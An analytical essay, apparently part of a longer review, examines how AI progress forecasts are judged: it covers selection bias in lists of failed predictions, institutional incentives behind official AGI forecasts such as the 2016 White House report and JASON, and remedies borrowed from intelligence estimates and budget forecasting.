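Someone who collects forecasts after the event can find either hype or underestimation in the same set, depending on which ones they choose. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to each of 100 events, and 30 of them happen. A person who collects only those 30 will report that the forecaster gave low odds to things that all came true, while a person who collects the other 70 will report that the forecaster took seriously many things that never happened. Both reports are accurate but misleading because each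 leaves out the rest of the forecasts.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 people whose deadlines passed unmet, all but one of whom had expected AI too soon. Including only missed deadlines almost guarantees this result, because someone who expected no AI before 2060 has no deadline that could have passed yet. When Keenable counted statements instead of people, the list grew to 44 claims by 30 people, and Musk's share rose from one entry in 23 to six in 44.

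AI Forecast Ledger selects "the loudest public predictions". Of the five it has settled, the only one that came true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win mathematics olympiad gold by 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 percent chance, but the ledger does not include their less publicized error.

Judging forecasts by their deadlines can give lopsided results. In 2024 the commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, and jessicata marks the forecast false, but a different OpenAI model solved one about eight months after his deadline. The median LEAP expert gave only a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, a forecast that was arguably further from the truth but missed no deadline.

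jessicata is open about the problem, describing the yearly list as a "convenience sample" and noting that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 on it, eight expected too much and one, jessicata's own, expected too little.

AI Impacts has tried to measure this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The survey dates for human-level AI were typically about a decade later than the dates in public statements, and up to two decades later. The comparison was rough, but it suggests that anyone who relies on volunteered predictions will overestimate the field's optimism.

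A fair sample would start with a list of people or institutions, chosen before anyone knew the results, and include everything they said about AI's progress in a set period. A prediction of "not for decades" would count as much as one of "next year", and a claim that someone repeated six times would count once. Each claim would need a probability and a written test that matched its wording. AI Forecast Ledger had two AI models independently check its verdict on Hinton, and they agreed, but their agreement doesn't make the number of radiologists a suitable test of his claim.

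The scorers would also have to wait for the deadline, so that guesses that were too high and too low had the same chance of being marked wrong, and compare the results with a simple trend. Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it, which would be a good rule for experts too. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, so a sample like this would take years to build. The AI Digest survey met several of these conditions for 2025, but it did not start from a list of people drawn up in advance.

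## Institutional incentives as a cause of error

Even a fair sample would show only how often institutions were wrong about general AI, without explaining why. A popular explanation is that they had something to gain. This is hard to test, because anyone can find a motive for a forecast after it has failed, and people are tempted to look for motives only in those they disagree with.

### Who gains from which answer

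Hibbard suspected that White House officials played AI down to avoid alarming the public. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, suspects nearly the opposite, that officials gain by making AGI look close. Its *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of imminent AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore what current AI is doing to people, and that the Biden and Trump administrations helped American companies in the race. Each explanation may fit some officials, but together they can't predict whether a ministry will make AGI look too distant or too close. There is clearer evidence that officials defer to experts. The White House council wrote that it concurred with a private-sector "consensus", and an official who repeats a consensus shares the blame with others if it turns out to be wrong.

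JASON told defence officials who were keen on AGI to spend little on it, although a defence office's need to justify its programmes might lead its advisers to exaggerate whatever it wants to buy. A subtler incentive fits the report better. The panel described AI as a key to the "Third Offset Strategy", the Pentagon's plan to keep an edge over rival powers, and noted "a growing public suspicion of AI", especially in military uses. A sponsor with those concerns would welcome a report that made near-term AI look ready and general AI look remote. The panel's errors about self-driving cars and general AI fit that incentive, but a panel that simply judged by the prototypes of 2016 would have erred in the same directions. The case for a motive is stronger for the 2024 China commission, whose job is to look for security risks in dealings with China, and which recommended a race to AGI without showing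 that China was racing to build it.

Scientific societies have come closest to admitting a motive. AAAI's 2025 report traced the field's reluctance to discuss the future to its past "winters", when funding dried up. This history explains why researchers avoided making predictions better than it explains why predicted dates were wrong. Horvitz and Selman's panel may have left out timing to protect the field, or because its members disagreed.

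In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) looks for the root causes of researchers' doubts about AI risk, compares those doubts with other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggests ways to reduce them. This approach risks explaining why people hold a belief before anyone has shown that it is false. For example, JASON's doubts about the reliability of deep learning have held up well, whatever caused them.

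The motive is easiest to see at AI companies, which need capital and staff. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) says that firms constantly describe AGI as "months or weeks away" and make this central to their pitch to investors. That overstates the claims of the companies' leaders, who were predicting AGI in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours in early 2025. 80,000 Hours agrees that the leaders want to raise funds, but notes that they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else. Their predictions have so far been slightly too early, which is about what one would expect from people with both a financial interest and inside knowledge. Not all executives talk this way. Gizmodo quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, calling the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff of Salesforce comparing the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis".

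Reasoning from company motives can itself produce bad forecasts. Many people in the AI Digest survey expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, the hacking test, because a high score would attract scrutiny. According to Epoch AI, this was one of two main reasons their forecasts were too low. Some also expected OpenAI to under-report dangers in its risk ratings, but the company went on to report them.

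Safety-minded funders and forecasters have little to sell, but they may share assumptions. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and laboratories have overlapping social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They cite no study of this, but the overlap is easy to document. Eli Lifland forecast in Steinhardt's contest, helped lead the Samotsvety team, co-wrote *AI 2027*, and commented on a draft of Epoch AI's article about the AI Digest survey. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, came third in that survey. This overlap does not show that the forecasts share an error, but it is a reason not to treat them as independent.

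Some forecasters also want a particular policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, was calling for a delay in superintelligence until 2040. Forecasters who want a slowdown have a reason to publish early dates, though they may want it because they sincerely expect those dates. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the scenario's model to the budget a city council draws up for a railway it has already decided to build, arguing that a skilled Excel user can justify anything. This charge does not fit the team's behaviour well, since the team moved its dates later and published an unflattering grade of its own predictions.

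### Mistakes that need no motive

Honest people can also produce a biased set of forecasts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimism draws people into AI research in general, not only into AGI research. Four-fifths of the surveys in AI Impacts' records were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, so the paper concluded that published dates were probably decades too early. It could not rule out that the AGI researchers simply knew more. Recent results suggest that at least some of them did, because the more optimistic groups' forecasts of AI milestones have usually been more accurate.

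Committee drafting can bury a minority view unintentionally. Staff from twenty agencies and seven White House offices sat on the subcommittee behind the 2016 report, and a second committee then had to agree to the text. With that many reviewers, the easiest sentences to approve are those that nobody objects to. The main text described a consensus, while the range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away, appeared only in a footnote. This looks like a minority view being edited out, but only the drafts could show whether the range had ever been more prominent. MIRI was very pleased with the report, which suggests that the drafters kept at least some of the safety researchers' concerns.

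Official reports can also rest on the same few experts. When JASON dismissed the threat from general AI in January 2017, it quoted the Stanford panel's report of four months earlier, calling it "a consensus effort". JASON also took one of its definitions of AGI from Wikipedia, along with the remark that the subject interests futurists and science fiction writers, and repeated that remark in its own summary. An official who read both reports might have thought that two groups had reached the same view separately. By contrast, Bundy (2016), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, credits the White House with drawing on a wide variety of sources.

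Other reports excluded general AI from the start. A slide from a study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a defence research centre, reads "We will address: Narrow AI not General AI". That limit is sensible for a study of what the military could use soon. But if every study sets the same limit, none will assess general AI, and a minister may take the omission as a sign that experts don't expect it.

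People can misjudge how AI affects even their own work. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. If a ministry had asked one of these programmers how much AI was speeding up software development, the programmer would have sincerely given an answer that sounded like hype.

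Officials rarely stay in their posts long enough to be embarrassed if a long-range forecast fails. Ed Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who co-chaired the White House subcommittee, said in Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017) that most of his colleagues in the technology office had come for "a couple of years". The interview took place in April 2017, six months after the first AI report came out. By then the reports were no longer on the main White House website, and the 20-year forecast in the covering letter had more than 19 years left to run.

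Forecasters risk more criticism when they are precise. When *AI 2027*'s lead author moved his date later, Marcus announced it as breaking news in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. *AI 2027* had given months and amounts, so critics could hold its authors to account within a year. They cannot do the same to a committee that wrote "decades" and gave no probability. Anyone watching would learn that vagueness is safer, and no rule requires an advisory body to be precise.

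### What the report's co-chair said afterwards

Felten's interviews and blog posts are the nearest thing to a drafting record for the 2016 report, and they are evidence against Hibbard's suspicion that it played down AI to keep the public calm. Felten, who called himself the "quarterback" of the administration's AI work, said officials took up the subject partly because Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had raised fears of losing control to a superhuman machine. He was asked for the main conclusion after he had returned to Princeton, when he had much less reason to reassure the public. He still ranked AI with the internet and mobile computing, which is close to the comparison Hibbard thought too small to be honest.

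"Like many computer scientists, I'm a Singularity skeptic," Ed Felten wrote in January 2018, referring to the supposed moment when machine intelligence explodes. The line comes from *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of his four posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduces his best argument, which concerns computer chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player who is 100 points ahead of an opponent should score 64 percent. Computing power and chess algorithms had improved exponentially for more than 30 years, yet the best programs' ratings had risen in a straight line. Felten concluded that exponential growth in the inputs to AI produces only linear growth in the output.

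Felten's argument depends on the Elo scale. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 percent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Felten acknowledged part of this difficulty in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, where he wrote that putting numbers on intelligence was "fraught with complexity". In a comment under the first post, Paul Christiano disputed another step, Felten's claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially, arguing that population growth had once been 0.001 percent a year and had later reached 1 percent.

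This is a sincere argument with a weakness in its method, but it does not settle the matter. Felten was writing about an intelligence explosion, not the 20-year forecast, and when a reader asked why he doubted general AI, he put off the answer to a later post. He also leaned towards optimism about AI, telling Princeton Alumni Weekly that people should look for its opportunities instead of seeing it as a "scary thing". One co-chair's recollections can't show what the other agencies wanted, or who chose the words "at least decades". The drafts, agency comments and meeting minutes could, but no published account draws on them. No similar interview exists for JASON or the China commission.

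### Forecasters with no institution to please

If institutional incentives caused all the errors, groups without those incentives should not make them. Survey respondents and tournament forecasters are two such groups, because respondents do not answer on behalf of an employer and forecasters gain by being right.

| Forecasters | Whom they might want to please | Reward for accuracy | Typical error |
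|---|---|---|---|
| White House and JASON, 2016–17 | Government | None | Missed the move to general-purpose systems |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Nobody obvious | None | Mathematics more than 20 years too late |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Nobody obvious | Yes | AI too slow, climate technology too fast |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Nobody obvious | A ranking | Test scores mixed, revenue far too low |
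| AI company leaders | Investors and recruits | None | Slightly too early |

Institutional incentives cannot be the only cause of error, because superforecasters did not represent a ministry and still badly underestimated AI. A general reluctance to expect change does not explain their error either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that the same people were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. Something about AI in particular misled them, perhaps that one better model can raise every benchmark score at once.

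The comparison doesn't rule out an effect from incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officials of 2016 privately gave general AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2036 but published a figure of 5 percent to avoid alarming the public. The tournament suggests that honest people might have said 15 percent when they should have said more, but it gives no information about the ten-point gap between the private and published figures. To measure that gap, someone would have to ask the same officials the same question twice, once for publication and once in private.

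The closest comparison to the White House's view is a 2016 AI Impacts survey of researchers, who were less sure that human-level AI was more than 20 years away. Incentives might explain the difference, but so might the framing of the survey's questions.

Institutions also influence tournament forecasts. One LEAP panellist relied on a confident remark by the Clay Institute's president about the Millennium problems when making a scored forecast. Superforecasters' caution about AI may also be a habit from earlier tournaments, where expecting little change often scored well.

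On this evidence, poor methods are enough to explain why so many forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. Incentives better explain why institutions left out probabilities, moved disagreement into footnotes, or gave no dates.

### RAND on independence and feedback

Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their examples concern AI tests rather than predicted dates. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This case is well supported, because RAND cites a clarification by Epoch AI, which built the test. In the other example, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking. Such arrangements can distort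 forecasts indirectly, since many forecasters extrapolate from test scores.

The RAND team had its own problem with independence. Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies under discussion, wrote most of the text between October and December 2025. The human researchers set the outlines, revised the drafts and checked every reference. They disclose the errors they corrected, including citations of papers that did not exist and claims that went beyond their sources. They saw no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction. The researchers also thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they assess, but also the sceptic Arvind Narayanan.

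The review contains some errors. It quotes Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, although Grace had found the spreadsheet error behind it in 2016. Armstrong and Sotala have given up the finding, which a check of the quotation's accuracy would not reveal. The review's wider point about missing track records still holds, but it also misdescribes FAOL, which is another reason to consult the original sources.

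The review also contradicts itself about whether forecasting methods are independent. It first says that surveys, markets and models are independent, so their shared move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal. Later it warns that the people involved share networks and make correlated errors. The warning is more credible, since Metaculus users cite the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts change what they predict. They quote Gordon Moore, whose 1965 observation about chips became an industry timetable, saying that such a rule becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company believes it will fall behind if it misses the timetable. Forecasts of early AGI could have the same effect by attracting money and talent. The review also rates capital investment as highly robust evidence of what the industry believes, because investors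 can lose their money. But if AI Now is right that companies raise the money by promising AGI, part of the investment results from the forecasts and can't confirm them.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it and acted to prevent what it predicted. Marcus notes that Vice President Vance had mentioned *AI 2027*. If governments took it seriously enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, as its authors now want, the forecast would look wrong. Scoring it fairly would require a record of what its authors expected if nobody acted, and they did not state that assumption clearly until 2026.

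### Remedies from other fields

Members of a committee can agree on the wording of a forecast while disagreeing about the odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, though all of them had approved the sentence. "Very unlikely" and "at least decades" may hide similar disagreement. Stating the odds as a number does not make a forecast accurate, but it would have let the officials of 2016 see whether they agreed.

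Recorded dissent helps only if it reaches the reader. In the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, the State Department's analysts recorded that they saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They were right, but the public version left out their dissent. Newspapers similarly left out the range in the White House footnote. A dissent on general AI therefore belongs next to the main claim, with its own probability.

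The best evidence on whether independence makes forecasts more reliable comes from economics. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official budget forecasts from 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, and more so three years ahead than one. Chile, where independent panels of experts set the main assumptions, avoided the bias. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which took over the Treasury's forecasting role in 2010, regularly publishes comparisons of its past forecasts with outcomes. Economic forecasts are easier to check than AGI forecasts because new growth figures come out every few months, while AGI may arrive only once. Anyone scoring AI forecasts would have to rely on milestones, despite their limits.

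Reviewing forecasts on fixed dates would help deal with the turnover of officials. Felten described how, after engineers rescued the failing HealthCare.gov website, the White House set up a standing team, eventually of more than 200 people, that could step in before a system was in serious trouble. A small permanent office could play a similar role for forecasts, reopening them on a fixed date whoever was in power. Sarma and colleagues add that officials often ignore forecasts because they can't tell from a bare probability what difference a decision would make. They suggest asking instead how the forecast arrival date changes under different policies.

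The National Science and Technology Council could have done most of this in 2016 with the material it had. A hypothetical forecast might read: "We put the chance of broadly human-level machines by October 2036 at 10 percent. Three of our members put it above 30 percent. We will reconsider in October 2020, or sooner if a single method starts doing work that used to need several." Researchers at the council's workshops had suggested watching for such a method. GPT-3 appeared in the spring of 2020, a few months before the review would have been due.
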